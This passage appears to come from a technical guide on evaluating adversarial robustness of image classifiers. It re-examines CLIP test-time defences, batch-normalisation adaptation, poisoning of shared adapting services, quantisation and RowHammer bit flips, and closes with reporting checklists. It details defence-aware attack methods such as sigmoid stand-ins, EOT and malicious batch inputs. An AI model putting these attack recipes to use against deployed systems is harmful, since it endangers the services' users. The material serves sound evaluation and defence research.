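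Some of these numbers can't be true robust accuracies, because true robust accuracy never rises with the budget. The 58.47% at 1/255 is an upper bound for every larger budget, so the true figure at 4/255 can't be 61.04%. In the 100-step column, the upper bound is 58.99%. Malik and colleagues attribute the dip at 1/255 to the difficulty of telling weak attacks from clean images. This is a sensible account of how the defence works, and it also implies that an attacker can do better by using less of the budget.

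Taking more steps also made the attack weaker. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Malik and colleagues' results for six defences were:

| Defence | Accuracy under 10 steps | Accuracy under 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 30.00% | 34.67% |
| DOC | 37.73% | 43.56% |
| MAC | 36.02% | 47.15% |
| Defend-CLIP | 70.13% | 79.19% |
| AOM | 74.26% | 83.38% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 77.67% | 83.00% |

DOC and MAC are variants of the counterattack idea, and AOM and Defend-CLIP are earlier feature corrections. The optimiser works properly, but it attacks the undefended model, which no user of the defended system runs on its own. Ten steps reduce that model's accuracy on this dataset to 0%, so the other 90 steps of a 100-step attack cannot lower it further. They still raise the loss, which moves the embedding further from the right class and makes the attack easier to detect and reverse. Malik and colleagues' measurements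 fit this, since r was larger after 100 steps than after 10 at the same budget.

AutoAttack doesn't fix this. Its standard version runs each attack only on images where the earlier ones failed. Against undefended CLIP, the first attack, which is untargeted, nearly always succeeds, so the targeted attacks and Square Attack rarely run. ReACT-CLIP scored 60.84% under AutoAttack on nine datasets at 4/255. This is evidence about one more attack on the encoder, which is much weaker evidence than four different attacks on the defence would provide.

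### More accurate under attack than without one

Strangely, ATAC was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones on all 13 datasets. On CIFAR-10, it classified 91.80% of attacked images correctly, compared with 79.39% of clean ones. The gap was largest on Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken. Accuracy there was 65.55% under attack and 16.45% on clean images.

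An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the defended system's true robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the system misclassified at least 12% of the images before the attack but classified them correctly afterwards. Counting an image as robust only if the system classified it correctly both before and after the attack would have removed these images from the robust count.

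Su and Balogh then raised the budget to 127.5/255, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.25%. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same mid-grey, and ATAC's flips and rotations are fixed, so its true accuracy there is about 10% at most. PGD therefore failed to find an existing adversarial example for about 88 of every 100 images. The step size may have contributed. The paper's default is ten steps of 1/255 from a random start, which can move a pixel at most 10/255 from its starting value, and Su and Balogh give no other setting for this test.

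But a weak attack would only explain accuracy close to the clean figure. For accuracy to exceed that figure, the defence must be getting information about the right answer, and Su and Balogh identify the attack as the source. Untargeted PGD uses the true label to move the image in the direction that most lowers that label's score. A defence that can work out this direction and reverse it can therefore move the image roughly towards the true class.

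Suppose a single number describes an embedding, positive for the true class and negative for a wrong one. CLIP narrowly misclassifies a clean image, with a value of −0.5. Its rotated copies scatter around the same value with no common direction, so ATAC doesn't move the embedding and the image stays misclassified. An attacker who doesn't check whether the image is already misclassified pushes the embedding to −4. The attack works less well on the rotated copies, which average −2. ATAC finds a consistent gap of 2 and moves the embedding by seven times as much, from −4 to +10. The attacked image is now classified correctly, even though the clean one was not.

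To test the explanation, Su and Balogh varied how much the attack depended on the true label. They used six datasets and up to 4,000 images from each:

| Attack on the encoder | CLIP alone | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD at 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| The same at 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| Untargeted PGD, stopping at the first error | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD away from the original embedding, with no label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
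| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21% | 35.44% |

None of the attacks tested takes ATAC into account. The targeted attack is nearly as effective as the untargeted one against undefended CLIP, but it lowers accuracy by 46 points more when ATAC is added. The headline figure therefore depended on which ordinary attack the tester chose.

Su and Balogh still describe the remaining accuracy as the best in the field, but they compare ATAC's results under the new attacks with other defences' results under the old one. On the same six datasets, R-TPT averaged 32.6% under untargeted PGD, not far below ATAC's 35.4% under the targeted attack, and on the flower and texture datasets R-TPT was ahead by at least seven points. The tables don't show how R-TPT would do against a targeted attack.

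Malik and colleagues later measured the same effect, which they call label leakage, in AOM and Defend-CLIP. They attacked every image, including those CLIP already misclassified, and varied the strength of the correction. At the worst settings, about two thirds of the originally misclassified images were then classified correctly. Reported robust accuracy reached 85.3% at an attack budget of 16/255, compared with 66.5% for undefended CLIP on clean images. When they applied the same correction to the same misclassified images without the attack, almost none were classified correctly. This control is convincing because the two runs differed only in the attack. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, the inflation was smaller, between 0.5 and 4.5 points depending on the attack budget.

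Malik and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only images that CLIP classifies correctly and passing the others through unchanged. All the ReACT-CLIP figures above follow this rule. It prevents images that CLIP already got wrong from counting as successes for the defence, and it brings reported accuracy back below the 66.5% ceiling. However, it doesn't change the attack. On an image that CLIP gets right, untargeted PGD still moves the embedding directly away from the true class, and a correction can still reverse the move. ReACT-CLIP recovers about 90% of the images that CLIP originally got right, at both 4/255 and 16/255. A defence that detects the attack's direction would produce similarly steady results, since a larger move is also easier to detect. ReACT-CLIP remains untested against an attacker who makes that direction harder to detect.

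### Attacking ATAC and TTC as whole systems

Su and Balogh, unlike most of the group, also attacked their complete defence. The obstacle is ATAC's on/off rule, which has no useful slope. They replaced it with a steep sigmoid,

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(τ − 0.85)))

where τ is now ATAC's similarity score. A score of 0.90 gives a correction at 88% of full strength, and a score of 0.80 gives 12%. Everything else in ATAC is differentiable, so the attacker can backpropagate through the original image and all five copies.

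The attacks followed two strategies. "Avoid" fools undefended CLIP while keeping τ low, so that the correction never switches on. "Lure" allows and even encourages the correction, but searches for an image that the system still misclassifies afterwards. The tests of TTC used an attack that Xing and colleagues had themselves proposed, also called Lure, and a new one. All the attacks had a budget of 4/255.

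| Dataset | ATAC, ordinary PGD | ATAC, Avoid | ATAC, Lure | TTC, ordinary PGD | TTC, Lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27% | 11.25% | 5.83% | 9.06% | 0.83% |
| Caltech256 | 90.86% | 47.50% | 15.83% | 27.25% | 4.58% |
| OxfordPets | 87.46% | 45.83% | 10.83% | 24.64% | 0.00% |
| StanfordCars | 70.80% | 18.33% | 4.17% | 12.84% | 0.00% |
| EuroSAT | 66.57% | 9.17% | 6.25% | 13.57% | 0.83% |
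| DTD | 76.06% | 15.42% | 3.33% | 11.40% | 0.42% |

The paper reports that ATAC's average accuracy falls from 76.67% to 7.21% under the Lure attack, and TTC's from 16.46% to 1.28%. The rows of the table instead average 79.67% and 7.71% for ATAC, and 16.46% and 1.11% for TTC. These discrepancies are small compared with ATAC's fall of about 70 points. The accuracies under the defence-aware attacks are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh used 240 images per dataset, so differences of a point or two mean little.

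Avoid does worse than Lure, which is surprising at first because undefended CLIP is easy to fool and the attacker only has to keep the correction switched off. Su and Balogh attribute this to a conflict between Avoid's two goals. Raising the untargeted loss pushes the embedding in a consistent direction, which triggers the correction. Their early-stopping and targeted attacks both produce a weaker signal of this kind, so a version of Avoid with a targeted loss would be worth trying.

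The remaining 7% is a loose upper bound on the system's robustness because Su and Balogh's attack was some way from the worst case, although they describe the 7% as "nontrivial robustness" that survives even under worst-case conditions. Their attack took ten steps, while Malik and colleagues' longer attack on the encoder alone took 100. Its loss also rewarded a high τ, which doesn't in itself make the system wrong. Tramèr and colleagues advise against this kind of loss. A follow-up could drop that term, run for several hundred steps from several starting points, and count an image as broken if either strategy succeeds.

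Part of TTC's fall in this test may come from a weaker configuration, since Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for it, half what they used in the main comparison. They also count it in ATAC's favour that attacking it takes 0.65 seconds per image, against 0.15 for TTC, but the extra half second makes no practical difference to an attacker who needs to get only one image through a filter.

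It also matters who ran each test. An outside team re-tested TTC, but it had a competing defence to promote. ATAC's designers tested their own defence; they deserve credit for publishing the result, but had little reason to strengthen the attack. Malik and colleagues re-scored AOM, Defend-CLIP and other rivals under the corrected rule, but again attacked only the encoder. The published figures for ReACT-CLIP itself include nothing comparable to the Lure column.

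### Would the attacker really not know?

The designers justify the convention by arguing that an attacker can download CLIP's public encoder but can't see what each user has added to it. Xing and colleagues assume the attacker has the deployed model's weights and gradients but no access to what the end user does at test time. Malik and colleagues call this practical and also symmetrical, since the attacker doesn't know the defence and the defence has no information about the attacker's budget.

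This objection has some merit. An attacker who posts one altered image online, hoping to fool as many CLIP-based systems as possible, can't tailor it to each of them, so the ordinary PGD results are relevant. But even this attacker can choose among standard attacks and use any part of the budget, so the relevant figure is the lowest accuracy. For ATAC on six datasets, that is 35% rather than 81%. For ReACT-CLIP on nine datasets, the lowest published average is 56.40%, from Carlini and Wagner's attack at 1/255, and it applies to every larger budget as well. Malik and colleagues don't report a label-free attack or one that stops at the first error, and as explained, the targeted part of AutoAttack hardly ran.

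The symmetry is also imperfect, because the designers of both defences knew the attack quite well, while the attacker knew nothing about either defence. Malik and colleagues set the strength of their correction by running 10-step PGD on one dataset at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, and their main test uses the same attack at the same budgets. Xing and colleagues raised the number of counterattack steps from two to five when they tested at 4/255, and they concede that the right number is hard to choose if the attack's strength is unknown.

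The method can't be secret, because it is in a paper and Malik and colleagues have released their code, but a user could keep the settings private. ATAC's rotation angles, for instance, are easy to change, which meets the first of Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a good secret. Su and Balogh found that a different set of angles gave practically the same accuracy, 76.65% instead of 76.63% on five datasets. They also found that the size of the correction hardly matters once it exceeds about 3. These results help a user who wants to vary the settings, but they also suggest that the protection depends little on the exact values. An attacker could average the gradient over many plausible angles, as EOT does for random draws, and might not need the real ones. Nobody in this group has reported that experiment, which would test the secrecy argument far more directly than another attack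 on the bare encoder.

Xing and colleagues concede that adaptive attacks have circumvented earlier test-time defences, and they discuss a worst case in which the attacker knows about TTC. ATAC's accuracy falls from about 80% to below 8% when the attacker knows about the defence, so nearly all of its protection depends on the attacker's ignorance.

### What a test of ReACT-CLIP would need

ReACT-CLIP would not be especially hard to attack properly. Its noise measurements, averaging and second score are all differentiable, so only the final on/off decision needs a differentiable stand-in, such as a steep sigmoid. The defence draws new noise for each image, so the attack also needs EOT and a rule for how many draws it must succeed on.

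As with ATAC, the attacker could then either fool undefended CLIP while keeping the combined score below 0.7, or allow the correction and look for images that the system gets wrong after it. The first option looks promising at small budgets, because at 1/255, 6.8% of successful attacks on CLIP evaded the check even though they weren't designed to. An attacker trying to evade it would also use a targeted loss, start from small perturbations and stop as soon as the system erred.

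The computation is feasible. ReACT-CLIP runs the image encoder 14 times per image: once on the original, twice for the noise measurements, ten times for the average and once for the second score. An attack with 20 draws per gradient and 100 steps would therefore need 28,000 forward passes per image. At the speed Su and Balogh measured for undefended CLIP, the forward passes for 1,000 images would take about 28 hours on one workstation graphics card. Assuming the backward passes take twice as long as the forward passes, the whole attack would take three or four days.

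## Testing models whose parameters or statistics change in use

The CLIP defences process each image separately and do not change the stored weights, so a tester who copies the whole pipeline can attack the right function. Other systems recompute part of the network from the inputs they receive, so the weights an attacker reads from the file are no longer the ones that classify the next input. In the notation F(x, r, s), the state s affects the output and may depend on other people's inputs.

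### One image in two batches

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature h to a standard range:

h̄ = (h − μ) / σ

output = γh̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. In ordinary use, the network replaces them with averages stored during training, so it is a fixed function. But those averages can be badly wrong for photographs taken in fog or with a faulty camera. Some systems therefore compute μ and σ from each batch they classify. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports that this change alone lowered the error rate on a heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10 from 40.8% to 17.3%.

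Suppose the small classifier's score passes through such a layer, with γ = 1 and β = 0, before the classifier checks whether it is positive. The image (1.0, 0.5) has a score of 2 and true class +1.

| Scores in the batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised score of the image | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2**, 0, −1, −1 | 0 | 1.22 | +1.63 | +1 |
| **2**, 5, 4, 1 | 3 | 1.58 | −0.63 | −1 |

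The model classifies the same image correctly when it is batched with some images and incorrectly when it is batched with others, although nobody has attacked the image or changed the model's weights.

An attack on the network with its stored averages therefore tests a different function from the one in use. The FGSM step from earlier lowers the image's score to −0.5, so the original classifier gets it wrong. In the first batch, however, the step also lowers the batch mean, so the normalised score is +0.30 and the image is still classified correctly. The image is robust in that batch at a budget of 0.5, but in the other batch it is misclassified even without an attack. Robust accuracy for such a system means little unless the tester also reports the batch size, how the batches were filled and how many images in each were attacked.

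### Updating the network by lowering its uncertainty

Tent also changes γ and β. It has no labels to learn from, so it makes the network more confident, using the entropy of the predicted probabilities as a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Tent averages it over the batch and takes a gradient step to reduce it, with learning rate η:

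γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ

β ← β − η ∂H/∂β

A diagram in the paper shows plus signs in the updates, but lowering the entropy requires minus signs. The parameters γ and β make up less than 1% of the total, and all other weights stay frozen. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the updates lowered the error rate further, from 17.3% to 14.3%.

For the first batch in the example, the gradient is about −0.16 for γ and 0.03 for β. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, γ rises to 1.16 and β falls to −0.03. An image in the next batch with a normalised score of 0.02 now gets the answer −1 instead of +1.

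Tent applies the new μ and σ to the current batch, but by default it makes its predictions before it updates γ and β, so that update affects only later batches. A system can also update γ and β first and then classify the same batch, which gives the attacker a different function to attack. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists many relatives of Tent with different update rules, including one that learns only from low-entropy inputs and another that raises the entropy on unfamiliar inputs.

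### The hoped-for advantage of moving second

Tent's designers wanted to improve accuracy on corrupted images, but other researchers thought that updating a model during use might also defend it against attacks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) suggests that the defender could benefit from moving second, because the system updates the model after the attacker has produced the adversarial inputs. The table gives the defender's losses in the earlier game with two networks and two perturbations, but with the networks replaced by two sets of parameters for one network.

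| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters A | 1 | 0 |
| Parameters B | 0 | 1 |

The defender's loss falls from 1 to 0 if it chooses the parameters after the attack instead of before. Adaptation appears to change the problem from a min-max, in which the defender chooses parameters to minimize the largest loss the attacker can cause, to a max-min, in which the attacker chooses a perturbation to maximize the smallest loss the defender can achieve.

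In practice, though, nobody picks the parameters after seeing the attack. A program does so, following an update rule Γ that its designers wrote in advance. An attacker who knows Γ can run it on every candidate perturbation. Suppose the rule responds to both perturbations with parameters B. The attacker discovers this by simulation, sends perturbation 2, and the defender loses 1. The defender has still committed first, but to a rule instead of a set of parameters:

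min over Γ of (max over δ of L(Γ(x + δ), x + δ, y))

A rule that changes the parameters in response to the input can do better than any fixed parameters. For example, a rule that uses parameters B against perturbation 1 and parameters A against perturbation 2 withstands both, even if the attacker knows the rule. Adaptation could therefore help, but the right parameters have to be chosen from the altered input without a label. When the perturbation budget is large enough to turn every image the same mid-grey, the altered images are identical and no rule can do better than guessing.

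Simulating the rule takes more work than attacking a frozen network. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the attack as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the attacker's search contains the defender's own optimisation. If the rule takes one entropy step on the attacked input x′ before classifying it, the parameters become θ′ = θ − η∇H(θ, x′), and the gradient of the loss is

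∇L = ∂L/∂x′ − η · (∂²H/∂x′∂θ) · ∂L/∂θ′

The first term treats the updated parameters as constants, and the second accounts for the input's effect on the update. Standard software can compute both for a few steps. If the second term takes too much computation, an attacker can try leaving it out. With Tent's default order, the second term is zero for the current batch, so the attacker only has to include μ and σ in the backward pass.

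The attacker may not know the current state, the random draws or the other inputs in the batch. For this reason, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) calls access to the live weights an over-optimistic assumption and gives its attacker only the initial weights. This uncertainty helps the defender to some extent. If the defender in the table picks A or B by tossing a coin after the attack, the expected loss is one half for either perturbation. But an attacker can simulate many plausible histories and batches and apply EOT to them.

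A tester can avoid uncertainty about the model's state by saving the state before each batch and restoring it for every attack step. Comparing attacks that use the true state with attacks that use simulated states would measure how much keeping the state secret contributes to robustness.

### Nine adaptive defences re-tested

Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation during inference (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, 2022). They distinguish input purification, which alters the input, from model adaptation, which alters the network's parameters, statistics or internal activations. Seven of the nine defences also use an additional network, three use randomness and one uses a collection of other images.

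The first two defences in the table adapt the model, and the other seven purify the input. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which are at 2/255. "Static model" means the same classifier without the adaptive part.

| Defence | Running time | Claimed | Re-tested | Static model | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | Transfer from the static model |
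| Closed-loop control | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | BPDA |
| HD | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | BPDA and EOT, plus transfer |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | Label-only |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | BPDA, averaged over the purifier's steps |
| ATLD+ | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | Gradient through the whole defence |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | BPDA |
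| Natural supervision | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | BPDA and EOT |
| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | EOT |

Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine defences significantly improves on static ones. Five of them start from an adversarially trained classifier. Four of those five score between 1.0 and 5.5 points lower than the classifier alone, and the fifth does not improve on it. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that a defence does harm. Score-based purification does raise an undefended classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but adversarial training alone achieves more, and purification makes each prediction take 176 times as long.

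Several of the original figures were too high because AutoAttack, by default, returns an image unchanged when its attack fails or the image is already misclassified. The designers of some defences had run AutoAttack on the static model and passed its output to the full defence. Their static models were already robust, so most of the images they passed on were clean. For the stable neural ODE, accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's output and 52.2% on perturbations chosen to maximise the loss, whether or not they had fooled the static model. Perturbations that narrowly fail on the static model are worth transferring because the full defence may misclassify them.

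An attack can succeed with the incomplete gradient, as it did against closed-loop control. This defence adds corrections to each layer's activations and optimises them for each input. Its designers argued that differentiating through that optimisation was too difficult. The claimed accuracy was 50%, but Croce and colleagues could reproduce only 34.5% under an attack on the static model. They then let the defence compute its corrections, treated them as constants and took the gradient of the final forward pass, which keeps only the first term in the formula above. PGD with this gradient reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

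The anti-adversary defence changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it was already going to give. This almost never changes the answer, so it can't add robustness, but it flattens the loss and defeats attacks that rely on scores. A label-only attack left the same accuracy with and without the defence. Attacking the static model with cross-entropy and transferring the resulting images left 63.7% accuracy in both cases, which is lower than the figure in the table.

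Natural supervision is the only one of these defences that purifies each image by comparing it with others, and the released code took those others from the same attacked batch. Croce and colleagues also built a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. In that version, the defence no longer improved on the static model, even under a transfer attack, so the original gain may have depended on how the code formed its batches. They had to cut the batch size from 512 to 50 to fit the test on one graphics card. This may have weakened the defence, although transfer attacks gave nearly the same accuracy as its designers had reported.

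They first recommend attacking the static model too, as in the comparisons throughout the table, to check that the adaptive part adds robustness. Tests should include transferred near misses, score-based and label-only attacks, and a strong gradient attack on the full defence. If the gradient fails, they suggest several substitutes for the backward pass, including one that uses the purifier's intermediate images. For random defences, they suggest EOT or fixing the random seed at each attack step. An attack designed for the defence should also do better than one that ignores it. In the original tests of AID-purifier, the designers' tailored attack did not, which suggests that it was poor.

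These results are evidence against the idea that defences gain robustness by acting after the attack, since all nine do so and none gained much from it. They are weaker evidence about systems like Tent, whose state builds up from earlier traffic, because the nine defences start afresh for each input or batch.

### A wrapper for systems that keep adapting

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) tested SAFER, a defence for systems that carry their updates forward. SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each image, drops the version whose features agree least with the rest, and averages the predictions for the others. Tent or another adaptation method then updates the network from the averaged prediction.

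The test images show the same kinds of objects in four styles. For each style, the network trained on the other three and then adapted to the fourth. The attacker had no white-box access to the network, so Koziak and Guo trained a substitute on labelled images like those in the test and ran 20 steps of PGD on it at 8/255. The last three columns give accuracy when every image in the stream was attacked.

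| Style | Frozen, clean | Tent, clean | Frozen, attacked | Tent, attacked | Tent with SAFER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 78.82% | 83.72% | 12.40% | 4.98% | 71.74% |
| Cartoons | 75.51% | 83.45% | 22.94% | 35.62% | 79.24% |
| Photographs | 94.99% | 95.91% | 59.34% | 40.82% | 90.78% |
| Sketches | 71.10% | 78.31% | 55.61% | 29.91% | 76.33% |

SAFER works well against this attacker. When Koziak and Guo replaced PGD with AutoAttack, still computed on the substitute, accuracy on art paintings was 73.31%, compared with 73.10% under PGD. They take this as confirmation that the protection is not specific to PGD. The evidence is weak, because the first attack in AutoAttack had already fooled the substitute on every image, so the test in effect compared two versions of PGD.

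SAFER protected the network far less when the attacker knew about it. Koziak and Guo ran PGD on the defended network for art paintings, averaging the gradient over SAFER's random alterations. A single draw per step reduced accuracy to 13–18%, depending on the version of SAFER, and eight draws reduced it to 6–7%. Tent alone scored 1–2%. They give the starting accuracy as 80–84%, which is closer to SAFER's accuracy on clean images than to the 73% they report elsewhere for the transferred attack, but the fall is large from either figure. They call this a negative result and limit their claim to transfer attacks. The test covered only one style, but because the attack needed only a single draw per step, there is little reason to expect SAFER to do better on the others.

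### Inputs that steer the updates

An attacker can also target the adaptation itself. In the table above, Tent is more accurate than the frozen network on all four kinds of clean images but less accurate on three of the four kinds of attacked images. The attacked images may have corrupted Tent's updates, or adapting to the new style may have made the network more like the substitute, which had learned from labelled images of that style, so that the attack transferred better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

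The more serious problem in the batch example is that an attacker can make the model misclassify an image without changing that image. If the attacker replaces one of the low-scoring neighbours in the first batch with an input that scores 8, the batch mean rises from 0 to 2.25. The image (1.0, 0.5) then scores below the mean, and the model misclassifies it.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) was an early study of attacks in which a few malicious inputs in a batch change the predictions for other users' inputs. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* argues that earlier studies may have overstated the danger by giving the attacker too much access, such as to the live weights or other users' data. It also argues that every input the attacker sends, even a harmless one, should count towards the attack budget. The paper reports that its own attack, which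 uses less access, is more effective than those under the earlier threat models.

In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) restrict the attacker in a similar way. Several users share one service, which adapts on batches that mix their inputs. The attacker has the network's original weights but doesn't know the adaptation method, its settings, the later weights or anyone else's inputs. The attacker tries to make the service give a chosen wrong label to images that carry a certain visual pattern, while its other predictions look normal. This attack is harder to notice than earlier ones, which pushed a whole class towards one label and so made that label suspiciously common.

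The attacker prepares the malicious inputs offline, using only the original network and simulated batches. Nguyen and Nguyen tested them on three benchmarks of corrupted images, with two visual patterns and five adaptation methods, all of which adjust batch-normalisation layers. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. Between 67% and 97% of the marked images received the chosen label, compared with less than 4% without the attack. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the overall mix of labels hardly changed. The attack works only when the attacker's inputs share a batch with the victim's, so a service that never mixes users in a batch would block this version.

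Hiding the update rule and the current weights gave little protection here. The attacker didn't need them because all five methods let one input influence another through the same kind of layer. An unfamiliar kind of adaptation might have been harder to attack.

Nguyen and Nguyen also tested the attack against three existing defences. Filters that ignore low-confidence inputs did not help, because the network's confidence was higher on the malicious inputs than on ordinary ones. MedBN replaces the batch mean with the median to reduce the influence of a few extreme values, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute most of MedBN's apparent strength to gradient masking. The median depends only on the middle value, so its gradient is zero for every other input in the batch. The attacker avoided this by computing the input changes on the original network,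 which uses the mean.

The third defence averages the weights over time instead of using each update at full strength. It cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but the attacker raised it again to about 41% by adding ordinary image alterations such as blurring and cropping. Nguyen and Nguyen did not optimise the attack against the averaging, so 41% is not the worst case.

In federated adaptation, many devices adapt copies of one model and a server combines their updates, so damage to one copy can spread to the others. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls one device and sees only the combined model. It reports that malicious inputs on compromised devices can substantially lower accuracy on the other devices.

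A threat model for an adapting system has to specify how many inputs the attacker may send, whether those inputs share a batch with other users' inputs, and when the system resets to its original weights. A test that restores the original weights before every batch would miss any damage that builds up across batches.

### Rounded weights and memory faults

The weights a system runs can differ from those in the weights file even if the system never adapts. Developers often quantise a network for deployment, storing its weights as small integers, usually 8-bit, to save memory and time. If the tester attacks the full-precision original, the result is a transfer attack on the deployed network, which is very similar to the original.

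Suppose the small classifier's original weights were (2.8, −2.2) and quantisation rounded them to (3, −2). This rounding is much coarser than 8-bit rounding, but it has the same kind of effect. When the input changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.85), the original gives a score of −0.05 and misclassifies it, while the quantised copy gives 0.25 and classifies it correctly. Changing each coordinate by 0.5 in the same directions makes both misclassify the input. Adversarial examples that only just cross the original model's boundary can therefore fail on the deployed copy, and an attack that stops at the first error tends to produce such examples.

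The tester should count an attack's successes on the quantised copy and also attack that copy directly. Rounding the weights doesn't remove the input gradient, because the rounded weights are still constants. If the software also rounds the values passed between layers, that rounding masks the gradient, and the tester needs BPDA or a query method.

Hardware can change the weights too. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, a fault called RowHammer. In the usual 8-bit format, flipping just the first bit of a weight stored as 5 turns it into −123. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an 8-bit ResNet-34 that classifies photographs, in which fewer than five well-chosen flips did more damage than over 100 random ones. On CIFAR-10, such an attack reduced accuracy to 10.9%, about the level of guessing.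 The paper proposes protecting the most sensitive weights by moving them around in memory, and reports 91.71% accuracy with this protection in simulation.

Tests that change only the input don't cover this attacker. For a frozen network, an operator can detect altered weights by regularly comparing a checksum of the weights in memory with one computed when the network was loaded. That check doesn't work for the parameters an adapting system updates, because they are supposed to change.

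## Judging and reporting a robustness claim

Most people who judge a robustness claim read about the test instead of repeating it, so they need enough detail to tell whether the attack was serious and enough code to check it if they have doubts. The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues sets out what designers should give them.

### What a report should contain

A report starts with the threat model and an exact description of the deployed system, including every stage around the network and everything that can change between inputs. It also gives the accuracy on unchanged inputs. If the system can reject suspicious inputs, a single accuracy figure is not enough, because a system that rejected everything would stop every attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest a curve showing how each rejection threshold affects ordinary inputs.

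For each attack, a robustness report should give the loss, the step size, and the number of steps, restarts and random draws, and show that more effort would not have changed the result. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million.

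A tester who runs several attacks should combine them input by input. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the system still classifies input x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. With N inputs,

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σₓ minₐ c(a, x)

Suppose a system classifies 100 images correctly. One attack breaks 40 of them and another breaks 35, 20 of which the first also breaks. If the attacks are reported separately, the accuracies are 60% and 65%, and a reader would take 60% as the result. Together the attacks break 55 images, so the robust accuracy is at most 45%. For a randomised system, the tester should confirm each image's worst example on fresh random draws, since the worst of many noisy results tends to look worse than it is.

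Readers learn most from attacks designed for the specific defence, including the ones that failed. Tramèr and colleagues describe what they first suspected about each defence, what they tried and how they revised the attack, so a reader can see which ideas remain untested. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the attack with the defence's randomness fixed, and again with the defensive components removed. If the attack fails even without those components, it is probably faulty. A new attack should first succeed on a model already known to be weak.

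Designers should release the code and the exact weights they tested, with a short script that runs the whole defence on one input. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow their checklist mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, does not satisfy them all.

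### A weak report and its corrected version

Suppose the designers of the imaginary noise-adding classifier, whose threat model appeared earlier, publish this summary:

> Our defence adds random noise to each image before a frozen, adversarially trained network classifies it. The defence is robust to white-box attacks, with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 47% for the network alone. FGSM and other gradient attacks give similar results.

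The summary doesn't name the norm, the number of steps or the accuracy on clean images. A reader also can't tell whether the attack averaged over the noise, and the other attacks listed are too similar to PGD to add much. A corrected version, also with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Item | Corrected report |
|---|---|
| System | Noise stage and network, version 1.0, as deployed; code, weights and test script released |
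| Threat model | L∞ budget of 8/255; the attacker knows everything except the noise values; an attack succeeds if the system is wrong on more than 50 of 100 fresh draws |
| No attack | 84.0% on all 10,000 test images |
| PGD, 100 steps, one draw per step | 62.0% |
| PGD with EOT, 200 steps, 100 draws per step, 10 restarts | 46.1% |
| The same with the margin loss | 46.8% |
| Square Attack, 20,000 queries | 58.3% |
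| Transfer from the network without noise | 55.4% |
| Worst case per image over all attacks | 44.9% |
| Network without noise, worst case per image | 45.3% |
| Convergence | Doubling the steps lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, and doubling the draws by 0.2 |
| Sanity check | 10% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5 |
| Attempts that did not help | Attacking with a lower noise level; maximising the variation between draws |
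| Conclusion | At most 44.9% of the images are robust, and the noise adds no measurable robustness |

The original 62% came from an attack that used a single noise draw per step. The designers had claimed in their threat model that the attacker would fail on at least 60% of the images, and they have now refuted that claim. Their new result is less impressive, but other researchers can check it and try to lower it further.

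### SABRE and one line of code

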